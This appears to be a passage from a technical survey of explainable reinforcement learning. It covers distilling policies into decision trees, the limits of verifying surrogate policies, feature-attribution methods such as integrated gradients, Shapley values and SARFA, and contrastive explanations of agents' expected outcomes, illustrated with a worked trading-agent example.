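Even a small tree can be impossible to understand if it uses features like these. Nobody knows what they measure, because the network that processes the screen created them. For example, one path through the new Ms. Pac-Man tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A language model describing this path could only repeat that one feature was above its threshold and the other two were not.

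The lunar-landing tree is much clearer because its inputs are physical quantities. One of its paths leads to firing the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rate of rotation is at most 0.02. But *ReShap* prints its trees cut to a depth of three and reports fidelity and return for the full trees, so those scores don't apply to the trees people can read.

The drone trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* show that a surrogate may need to be large to match its agent closely. With five drones, a tree of depth 10 agreed with the network on 91.2% of decisions, and one of depth 15, with about 1,800 internal nodes, agreed on 97.9%. The 97.9% result also depended on 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. A tree of the same depth that used the drones' raw observations agreed on only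 78.2%.

A person can check any one decision by following at most 15 tests. Reading the whole policy means working through about 1,801 leaves, which would take 30 hours per drone at a minute each. The researchers suggest that auditors extract parts of the tree, each with 8 to 15 nodes, that lead to likely collisions. This is practical, but it works only if the auditor already knows which failures to look for.

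Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose a way to measure a policy's readability without recruiting people. They use the time a computer needs to calculate one action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They first write out every policy as plain Python code, operation by operation, because calls to software libraries hide complexity. Without this step, models of very different sizes got almost the same scores.

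When policies were distilled for simple control tasks such as cart-pole, trees had shorter calculation times than small neural networks, which agrees with user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations. However, a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. By these measures, the drone tree would do well on calculation time but badly on size.

The measures are quick to compute and repeatable, but they don't show whether the inputs mean anything to a reader. If feature 13 turned out to be the distance to the nearest ghost, renaming it would change the program's size by only a few bytes but make the program much easier to understand.

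### Actions that are quantities

The percentage of matching decisions is not a useful measure when the action is a quantity, because the surrogate tree and the agent's network will almost never output exactly the same number. Researchers can instead measure the average size of the difference, but even a small difference can change the agent's behaviour over time.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a network learned to balance a pole on a moving cart by applying any force between −3 and 3. The surrogate was a decision tree of depth seven, which can output at most 128 different forces. Like the network, it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But the network held the pole almost still with small adjustments, whereas the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, rocking the pole from side to side. The study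 reports a swing of about 0.5 radians each way, which can't be right, because an episode ends if the pole tilts by more than 0.21 radians.

The return did not reflect this chattering, because the reward was 1 for every step that the pole stayed up. The chattering would wear out the parts of a real machine. The researchers suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter but have not tested this.

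Chattering would be expensive in a market. Suppose a trading agent can hold any position and its network settles at 2.5 units. A surrogate tree whose nearest outputs are 2 and 3 might switch between them at every step. Over 100 steps, this would incur trading costs for 100 trades that the agent would not make, and a reader of the tree would wrongly conclude that the agent trades at every step.

### Why a proof does not carry over

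Fidelity is an average over a sample of states, whereas a safety proof has to hold in every state it covers. Suppose the trading surrogate is a tree that never buys when it already holds three units, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The network may agree with the tree in 999 states out of 1,000 and buy a fourth unit in the remaining one. The network then breaks the limit even though the proof about the tree is correct.

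*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* puts a bound on the difference:

network's chance of failure ≤ tree's chance of failure + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network disagree. The two behave identically until their first disagreement, and the bound assumes the network fails from then on. The trees had a 0.3% chance of a collision in a run of 200 steps, and ε was 0.021. The bound is therefore 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound would prove that the networks stayed under the 1% safety limit only if the trees disagreed with them less than about once in 28,600 decisions.

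The researchers therefore also simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This was close to the trees' figure, probably because only 7% of the disagreements happened when another drone was within two cells. Other results differed more. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for the trees. The simulations are good evidence about the networks, but running them didn't require a tree.

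Even the result about the trees is not a strict proof. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers checked drones in pairs and estimated from recorded runs how the surrounding drones would behave. They put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points, which alone exceeds the 1% limit. The researchers nevertheless state that the total is well below that limit.

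### Making the readable policy the agent

If the tree replaces the network and makes the decisions itself, as in Bastani and colleagues' verified Pong player, there is no separate agent to misdescribe.

A decision tree distilled from a network may earn less return than the network, because the network may have learned a policy that no small tree can represent. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that such a tree can be arbitrarily worse than the original. It can also be needlessly large, because it copies details that don't matter. They instead change the problem before training so that every policy the agent can learn is a tree.

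They add a lower and an upper bound for each input to the state, and they add actions that ask questions about the inputs. Suppose the trading agent's inputs are all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One decision might go as follows:

1. All the bounds start at 0 and 1, so the policy knows nothing about the market.
2. The policy asks whether imbalance is above 0.6. It is, so the bounds on imbalance become 0.6 and 1.
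3. The policy asks whether inventory is above 0.5. It isn't, so the bounds on inventory become 0 and 0.5.
4. The policy buys, the market moves and all the bounds return to 0 and 1.

The policy receives only the bounds, not the inputs. Two market states that give the same test results must therefore lead to the same next test or the same trade, as in a decision tree. The researchers write out the tree by starting from the widest bounds, recording the test that the network selects, and following both possible results until each branch ends in a trade. The tree reproduces the trained policy exactly, so it can replace the network.

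Each question has a small penalty. If the penalty is 0.01, another question is worth asking only if it raises expected return by more than 0.01. A designer who wants a smaller tree can raise the penalty and accept a lower return.

The method also makes training harder. If the agent makes five queries before every action, an episode of 1,000 steps becomes one of 6,000. After each trade, the policy receives the same blank bounds whether the market has moved for or against it, so the usual estimates of future reward no longer work. Topin and colleagues solve this by giving the full state to a second network, which estimates values during training. They report cases in which their trees performed better than trees fitted to a trained network.

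A more ambitious aim is to find the best possible tree of a given size. If each of the trading agent's three inputs has nine possible thresholds, there are 27 possible tests. A full tree of depth two has three tests and four leaves, which gives 27³ × 3⁴, or about 1.6 million, possible trees. At depth three there are about 69 trillion. An algorithm can't choose the best action for each leaf separately, because the action at one leaf affects which states the agent reaches later, and so which actions are best at the other leaves. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods for representing optimal policies as trees often do not scale to large environments.

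The return lost by making a policy readable depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues found that lunar lander policies could be made simpler, up to a point, without losing reward. Only the simpler policies solved Pong. None of their distilled policies reached the score they required in Seaquest, an Atari game that they described with 180 inputs. These results are evidence against the common assumption that a readable policy always performs worse, but they give little reassurance for problems with hundreds of inputs.

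Another option is to keep the network but add a shield, a program that blocks any action whose risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. Unlike a proof about a surrogate, a proof about a shield applies to the system in use, because the network can act only through the shield. But the proof depends on an accurate model of the environment. An inventory limit needs only a simple model, since the agent's own trades determine its inventory, but a limit on losses would need a model of prices.

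A shield may allow several actions in each state, so a single tree describing it becomes too large to be a useful explanation. Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into smaller trees. The first classifies a situation as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe, and the second shows which actions the shield allows there and why. If a user asks about a blocked action, a third tree shows how it could lead to a violation even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards. These trees explain why the network could not take certain actions, but not why it chose a particular action from those allowed.

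## Which inputs made the agent choose this action?

Action attribution gives each input a score for its part in the agent's choice, such as 1.5 for order-book imbalance and −0.5 for volatility. The scores describe the agent's own network, so in principle they don't rely on a surrogate policy that might act differently. But they depend on which of the network's outputs we divide among the inputs, and on the baseline we compare each input with.

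### Three possible targets

The trading agent's Q-values are 1.8 for buy, 1.0 for hold and −1.7 for sell. We could measure how much each input contributes to the probability of buying, the Q-value of buying, or the gap of 0.8 between the Q-values of buying and holding.

The choice of which quantity to explain matters for any input that shifts all three Q-values equally, like the rise in volatility described earlier. Such an input changes the Q-value of buying but not the gap or the probability of buying, since even a softmax policy depends only on the differences between Q-values.

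*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example in which an agent's best move is north from every square of a small grid. Moving north is worth 8 from the two squares in the first row and 9 from the two in the second. For an agent in the first row, the row number gets a score of −0.5, because knowing it lowers the expected return from the average of 8.5 to 8. This score correctly explains the Q-value, but the row number did not influence the choice, because the agent would go north without knowing it.

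The gap is therefore the better target for the question "Why buy instead of hold?" *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the action counterfactual difference and also defines a second quantity, the difference in value between the states the two actions lead to. The second quantity leaves out the immediate reward, so for a trading agent it would miss the fee paid on the purchase.

The three main methods below are all linear, so subtracting the holding scores from the buying scores gives the scores for the gap between the two Q-values. If volatility scores −0.9 for buying and −0.4 for holding, it scores −0.5 for the gap. The probability of buying is a natural target for an agent that randomises. But if an agent always takes the best action, that probability is 1 wherever buying is best, so it cannot show how close the decision was.

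### Gradient saliency

To compare the methods, suppose that the gap between buying and holding depends on imbalance and volatility as follows, with inventory fixed at its present value:

gap = −0.2 + 1.6i − 0.4v − 0.2iv

Here i is 0 when imbalance is at an ordinary level and 1 when it is at its present level, and v is defined the same way for volatility. In an ordinary market, the gap is −0.2 and the agent holds. In the present state, it is 0.8 and the agent buys.

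Gradient saliency measures how steeply an output F changes with each input xᵢ at the present state:

saliencyᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

We calculate the slopes by feeding the state into the network, picking the output to explain, and working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. This takes little compute, and training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. In the example, the slopes are 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 for imbalance and −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 for volatility.

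These slopes need no baseline because they describe only the effect of a tiny change to the present state. For the same reason, they don't explain how the gap reached 0.8. The slopes add up to 0.8, but the gap rose by 1.0 from its ordinary level.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example where gradient saliency fails. A function of one input rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0. A trading agent's gap could level off in the same way once imbalance is very strong, and gradient saliency would then give imbalance a score of zero even though it had determined the action.

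### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, is to measure the slope all the way from a baseline state x′ to the present state x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average:

1. Choose the baseline.
2. Mark evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the present state.
3. Calculate the gradient at each point.
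4. Average the gradients for each input, and multiply the average by the input's total change.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact answer, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. For the function that levels off, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is full credit. In the trading example, the average slopes are 1.5 for imbalance and −0.5 for volatility, which add up to 1.0, the whole change in the gap. Exact scores add up to the whole change in the output for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. This property is called completeness, and it provides a quick way to check whether the program used enough points.

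The scores now depend on the baseline. If the agent already preferred buying by 0.8 in the baseline state, the scores would have to add up to zero, however strong the present imbalance was. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects.

Agents often have no state that serves as a meaningful baseline. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an all-zero baseline for Atari-playing agents and conceded that it was not meaningful there. For the trading agent, zero inventory is ordinary, but zero volatility means a price that never moves. Averages are not safe either. If the agent usually holds either no units or three, its average inventory is 1.5, which it can never hold.

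### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs. Let v(C) be the output when only the inputs in the set C are known, and let n be the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds when the inputs in C are already known. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what an input adds when we reveal the inputs one at a time, in every order.

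In the trading example, the gap is −0.2 with neither input known, 1.4 with imbalance alone, −0.6 with volatility alone and 0.8 with both. An unknown input here simply takes its ordinary level. Two inputs have two orders:

| Order | Imbalance adds | Volatility adds |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance first | 1.4 − (−0.2) = 1.6 | 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6 |
| Volatility first | 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 | −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4 |
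| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The scores add up to 1.0, which is the change in the gap from −0.2 to 0.8, not the final gap of 0.8, so readers need the starting value to interpret them correctly. Imbalance turned a slight preference for holding into a clear preference for buying, and volatility cancelled a third of imbalance's effect.

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties. The scores add up to the total change, inputs that always add the same amount get the same score, an input that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of each output's scores. Beechey and colleagues (2025) illustrate the rule with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties make a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

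Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in the trading example because its formula is simple, but they can differ. Suppose an agent's order size is the smaller of two numbers, the units its signal justifies (1) and the units its inventory limit leaves free (3), and that both are 0 at the baseline. The signal is always the smaller number on the straight line from the baseline to these values, so integrated gradients attribute the whole order to it. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because neither can produce an order without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the numerical example, consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

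For Shapley values, the baseline is the rule for filling in unknown inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common rules. The first gives each unknown input a fixed reference value, as above. The marginal approach draws the unknown inputs from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional approach draws them only from cases that match the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of rule is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. The uniqueness proof doesn't help with this choice because it assumes v is given.

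### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek take the conditional approach in their framework, SVERL, and define v separately for each of the three things they want to explain:

- For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of the action over the states the agent visits that match the known inputs.
- For predictions, it is the average estimate of the return over the same states.
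- For outcomes, it is the return the agent would really get if it had to act on the known inputs whenever it was in this state and could see everything in every other state.

The main example is a car that reads two road signs. The first shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and arrives. Each move has a reward of −1 and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map.

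The arrow and the distance get equal scores in every case, because each is enough to tell the car which junction it has reached:

| What the score explains | Each input's score, first junction | Each input's score, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, seeing the sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, and the two inputs share the increase. The outcome scores are zero because both turns are equally good. The prediction scores are negative because the sign shows that the car is at the junction with the lower return, 8 compared with an average of 8.5. At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would get 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4. Seeing the sign raises that average by 5, and the two inputs share this increase too.

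An input can thus raise the probability of an action, make no difference to the return and lower the forecast at the same time. These effects also differ in a small version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, where the agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue scores highly for behaviour and outcome because it narrows down the next guess. It has a large negative score for prediction because a clue of zero would have revealed the code.

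Explaining a value estimate can also miss the inputs that matter most to the action. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its expected return is zero on every board. Beechey and colleagues show that every square therefore has a prediction score of zero, even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. The outcome scores correctly highlight those two marks. Explaining the gap between two Q-values would also work better here than explaining the state's value, although the gap is itself a difference between two predictions. If a loss scores −1, blocking is worth 0 and failing to block is worth −1, and that gap exists only because of the opponent's marks.

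These scores describe single decisions. For behaviour and predictions, averaging them over a long run cannot show which inputs matter in general. The 2025 paper proves that every input's average is exactly zero over the states the agent visits, because each score measures a departure from the average over those same states. To explain a general pattern, Rachum and colleagues propose scoring how much each input contributes to a measure of that pattern. For a simulated driver, the distance to the car ahead might add 0.23 to the measure and relative speed might subtract 0.11.

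### Faster approximations

An exact calculation needs v for every subset of the inputs. Three inputs have 8 subsets, and 36 have about 69 billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that replaces the calculation with two neural networks.

The first network receives states with a random subset of inputs blanked out and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. It cannot distinguish states that differ only in the blanked inputs, so its best prediction is the average over those states, which is v(C), where C is the set of inputs left visible. The second network outputs a score for each input and learns to make the scores in any subset C add up to v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the output with all inputs blanked out. A final correction divides any remainder equally among the inputs. After training, one pass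 through the second network gives all the scores for any state.

In a version of Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, where the exact answer is known, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training took about as many updates with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states as it did with 24 inputs. Nobody can calculate the exact scores at that size, and Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training error there shows that the second network explains the first one well, but not that it explains the agent.

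Another version leaves out the first network. Whenever it needs v(C), it picks one random state that matches the known inputs and uses the agent's action probability in that state. The individual values are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small game, this version halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. However, it needs matching states to pick from. In a market, prices and volumes hardly ever repeat exactly, so there may be none, and a model would have to generate them.

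An agent's explanations go out of date if it keeps learning, so Beechey and Şimşek trained the explaining networks alongside the agent. Errors rose sharply whenever the policy changed quickly if these networks got only one or two updates per agent update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty.

Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, object to the extra network that fills in for hidden inputs, because the explanations then describe that network and not the agent. They train a single network with inputs hidden at random, and use it both to choose actions and to supply v. To test it, they compared its ranking of the inputs with the exact ranking, where a correlation of 1 means the same order:

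| Game | One network for both | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Minesweeper, 4 × 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The single network is better in all three, but a correlation of 0.67 still leaves many inputs in the wrong order, and the boards have only 9 or 16 squares. The method also cannot explain an existing agent, because the agent has to learn with hidden inputs from the start.

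Farhadyar and colleagues' more original contribution is to calculate how much each input reduces the agent's uncertainty about the return. They separate the uncertainty caused by hidden inputs from the randomness that would remain if the agent saw everything. For example, two trades can have the same expected return while one is far riskier, so a trading agent's volatility input might score close to zero for expected return but very high for uncertainty.

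### SARFA

A simpler approach is to remove one input at a time and see what changes. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) argues that earlier methods of this kind highlighted too many inputs. In one of its chess examples, a program moves its bishop to trap two enemy pieces. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move much worse, so methods that track the value of the position or of the move mark the queen as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive, so the pawn is marked as important too, though it has nothing to do with the trap.

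Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has a term for each problem. It works as follows:

1. Convert the Q-values into shares with a softmax, P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,·).
2. Remove the feature to get a new state s′, and calculate the drop in the chosen action's share, Δp = P(s,a) − P(s′,a).
3. Leave out the chosen action, recalculate the shares of the others before and after the removal, and measure how much they changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if they did not change at all.
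4. Set K = 1/(1 + D), and combine the two terms in the score 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

Removing the queen lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount, so Δp and the score are both close to zero. Removing the pawn changes the shares of the other moves, which makes D large and K small.

For the trading agent, buying has a share of 0.68. Suppose that returning imbalance to its ordinary level lowers the Q-value of buying from 1.8 to 0.4 and leaves the other two Q-values unchanged. The share of buying falls to 0.34, so Δp is 0.34. K is 1, and the score for imbalance is 0.50.

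The formula has weaknesses that the chess examples don't show. When Δp is small, the term for irrelevant features, K, has little effect on the score. With Δp at 0.1, halving K from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 0.18 to 0.17. The scores also depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the agent's best action in any state, but it makes the softmax give that action almost the whole share. And because scores are meant to lie between 0 and 1, they can't show that an input such as volatility counted against the purchase.

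Puri and colleagues tested the method on 40 chess players, who each saw 15 puzzles with or without highlighted pieces. Players solved 57% with no highlighting, 72% with SARFA's, and 41% and 25% with that of two earlier methods, so poor attributions led to worse results than none. The paper's text describes the method that scored 25% as marginally better than no highlighting, which the paper's figures contradict. The study shows that SARFA finds pieces that matter for a good move, but not that players understood the program better, since each puzzle has one correct answer whatever the program is doing.

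### Reconstructing the actions of a randomised policy

Chen and colleagues object instead to explaining only the action the agent took. Many agents draw their action at random from a set of probabilities, so such an explanation leaves out the other actions the agent might have taken. An agent that buys with probability 0.7, holds with 0.2 and sells with 0.1 will sometimes sell in a state where nearly everything favours buying.

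One method labels each feature with the action for which that feature has the highest score. In Pac-Man, a piece of food to the west should get the label "go west". The method then uses the labels to predict the agent's action, either by a majority vote among the features within a certain distance of the agent or by a vote in which nearer features count for more. The agreement score is the share of states in which this prediction matches the agent's top action.

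The researchers added the distance limit because ordinary attributions had been misleading. Maps for Pac-Man often highlighted food and ghosts on the far side of the maze, but altering distant features hardly ever changed the agent's action. Removing one feature at a time gave the best reconstructions in most games, ahead of saliency and integrated gradients. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to agents at different stages of training. The moves of an agent that had not yet won a game already depended on where the ghosts were, but not yet on where the food was, so it had learned to survive before learning to score.

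The method achieves less for randomised policies than the argument for it suggests. The agreement score checks only the most probable action, so a reconstruction could score perfectly whether the agent buys with probability 0.7 or 0.99. The researchers defined distance using their knowledge of each game, and there is no obvious equivalent for a market. Beechey and colleagues' behaviour scores handle randomness more directly. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so each input's scores across the actions add up to zero. If imbalance adds 0.3 to the probability of buying, its scores for holding and selling show how much of that 0.3 came from each.

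### Correlated inputs and impossible states

All these methods except plain gradients compare the present state with states in which something is missing or different, some of which could never occur. For a Pac-Man agent whose inputs are 0 or 1, integrated gradients pass through boards where the input for a ghost is 0.5. A trading agent's inputs might include the latest price and its average over the last ten steps, and sampling the two separately may pair a price of 100 with an average of 20. The network still produces Q-values for such states, but it was never trained on them. *ReShap* warns that simply masking inputs can make attributions unreliable for this reason. Beechey and colleagues note that a special value for "unknown" has the same problem unless the agent encountered that value in training.

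The conditional approach avoids impossible states, but when inputs are correlated, it can give credit to an input the policy doesn't use. Suppose that the car at the road signs uses only the arrow. In the two states it visits, 10 miles always goes with a right arrow and 2 miles with a left one, so the distance alone predicts the turn. The conditional approach therefore gives the distance half the credit. The marginal approach correctly gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0, but its calculation has to include a nonexistent sign with a right arrow at 2 miles.

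Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach, arguing that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree and that a policy's response to an impossible state is meaningless. This is a good argument if the aim is to learn what information the agent's behaviour reflects, but a poor one for an auditor who wants to know whether a trading agent uses the client's identity. If some clients always place large orders, conditional scores could attribute decisions to identity even when the network based them on order size alone.

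The difference can be large even with two inputs. In the trading example, setting imbalance to its ordinary level gave a gap of −0.6 for volatility alone. If high volatility usually comes with heavy selling, a conditional calculation would fill in a lower imbalance, and the gap might be −1.0. With the other three gaps unchanged, the Shapley value for imbalance would rise from 1.5 to 1.7 and the value for volatility would fall from −0.5 to −0.7, although the agent, the state and the purchase are the same. Conditional scores also depend on which states the agent has visited, so the same policy can get different scores for the same decision after a month of falling prices.

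Removing one input at a time can understate the importance of correlated inputs. If a driving agent can work out the turn from either the arrow or the distance, hiding only one of them doesn't change its action, so both score zero. Shapley values avoid this because they also include the case where both are hidden.

Choices like these explain much of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend reporting the baseline and the rule for missing inputs alongside any published scores. Masking and stability tests can catch some bad attributions, but they cannot show which rule suits the reader's question.

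The scores also don't predict the effect of changing an input in the real world. Imbalance scored 1.5 because the network's Q-values differ between two sets of input values. A trader who placed large orders to raise the imbalance would also change the price, the volatility and other traders' orders, and the agent would respond to all of these changes.

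## What did the agent expect to happen if it had acted otherwise?

In the trading example, order-book imbalance scored 1.5 and volatility −0.5 as explanations of why the agent preferred buying to holding. A trader can see from these scores which readings favoured buying, but not what was wrong with holding. The scores could be identical whether holding would have missed a price rise, left the agent stuck with a falling asset, or merely delayed the same purchase by a step.

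A contrastive explanation compares the predicted consequences of the chosen action with those of the alternative. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that reason from explicit beliefs and goals, participants preferred contrastive explanations in some scenarios and full explanations in others, and their quality ratings for the two types did not differ significantly.

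### What a Q-value leaves out

The Q-values of 1.8 for buying and 1.0 for holding each sum up an action's expected consequences in one number. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that it is not always possible to recover those consequences from the number. In the paper's example, an agent can take an upper or a lower route, and both end in a reward of 2. The starting state is worth 2 either way, so you can't tell from its value which route the agent will take.

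Someone with a simulator can still run the agent and watch where it goes. But this shows what does happen, which may differ from the estimates on which the agent's choice rests. Yau and colleagues record those estimates in a "belief map", H, which they train alongside the Q-values:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a′) − H(s,a) ]

This is the Q-learning rule with the reward replaced by 1(s,a), a marker for the state and action just visited. The action a′ has the highest Q-value in the next state. H(s,a) becomes a list of how often the agent can expect to reach each later state and action, with later visits discounted. If the Q and H tables both start at zero, multiplying each entry of H(s,a) by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the agent's Q-value. This equality is not guaranteed for neural networks.

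In blackjack, one agent learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands and stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did this because it overestimated how often another card would make it go bust. Simulating hands forward would not have revealed this mistake, because it would have given the true odds instead of the agent's estimates.

### Temporal policy decomposition

A belief map shows where the agent expects to go, but not when. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, instead predict an expected future outcome for each step ahead. O_h(s,a) is the average outcome h steps after the agent takes action a in state s, if it follows its policy from then on. The outcome can be a reward or an event, such as running out of fuel, in which case O_h is the event's probability. When the outcome is the reward,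 the predictions add up to the Q-value:

Q(s,a) = O₀ + γ O₁ + γ² O₂ + …

The predictions come from fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning, which works as follows:

1. Define F_h(s,a) as the discounted total of the outcomes over the first h steps, with F₀ = 0.
2. Take a recorded step in which action a in state s produced outcome o and led to state s′.
3. Ask the policy which action, a′, it would take in s′.
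4. For each h, move F_h(s,a) part of the way towards o + γ F_{h−1}(s′,a′).
5. After training, recover each prediction by subtraction: O_h = (F_{h+1} − F_h) / γ^h.

Only the next action, a′, has to come from the policy. The recorded action a can be anything, including one chosen at random, so one recorded "hold" improves the estimate for holding even in a state where the policy always buys. Averaging over complete runs of the policy would not work, because the policy never holds in that state.

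The predictions must stop after some finite number of steps, H. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, those after step H can contribute as much as γ^H / (1 − γ) to the Q-value. At γ = 0.9, that is 3.5 for H = 10 and 0.42 for H = 30.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out. Each move uses a unit of fuel, gives a reward of −1 and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The reward is 10 for collecting the passenger, 20 for delivery and −100 for running out of fuel. With ten units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi driving straight to the passenger and finishing after about ten steps. With nine units, they showed it refuelling first and collecting the passenger only from about step 18. Comparing the two shows that the policy switches to refuelling first when the starting fuel drops from ten units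 to nine.

In another state, the policy moved south despite a predicted chance of about 50% that the taxi would run out of fuel at step 6. South was still the better of two bad options, because moving east, after which the taxi would refuel first, carried a comparable risk and made the journey longer. Without the predictions for east, the choice would look reckless, since the expected penalty for going south was about 50 and the trip earned only 30.

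### Buying and holding, step by step

Suppose the trading agent owns one unit, each trade costs 0.1 in fees, and a new unit starts to earn one step after the order. The predictions might be:

| Steps ahead | Inventory if it buys | Inventory if it holds | Profit if it buys | Profit if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At γ = 0.9, the discounted profits add up to about 1.8 for buying and 1.0 for holding, which match the Q-values. The agent prefers to buy because the price is forecast to jump by 0.9 on the next step. If it buys now, it will own two units when the price jumps, whereas if it holds, it will own only one and then pay the same fee for a second unit too late to profit from the jump.

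The table also shows that "hold" means holding for one step and then following the policy, which buys on the next. The comparison is correct for that case, but it doesn't answer a trader who wants to know why the agent didn't stay out of the market all day. *TalkToAgent* (2025) therefore separates questions about a different action at one moment, a different style of behaviour and an entirely different policy.

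*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) gives users a side-by-side visual comparison of the outcomes of the agent's chosen action and an alternative. In its user studies, this comparison helped people understand agents, and it helped more when combined with reward decomposition.

### Tracing an action to a goal

A causal model also shows how an action leads to its result. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, use a graph in which the arrows between variables are labelled with actions. For the trading agent, one chain might run from buying to inventory to profit. A researcher draws the arrows and estimates the size of each effect with regressions on the agent's recorded steps. The explanation gives only the start of the chain and the goal at its end.

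The main example comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. When asked why the agent did not build barracks, the system answers that a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The system bases this answer on a comparison between the one depot the agent has and the three that are best according to the model. The answer includes the agent's purpose but not how much worse building barracks would have been.

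Madumal and colleagues asked 120 people to predict the agent's next action in eight clips. Those who had seen causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 9.0 for those who had seen lists of relevant variables and 8.5 for those who had seen no explanation. The gain was statistically significant but modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The causal explanations did not significantly increase trust in the agent.

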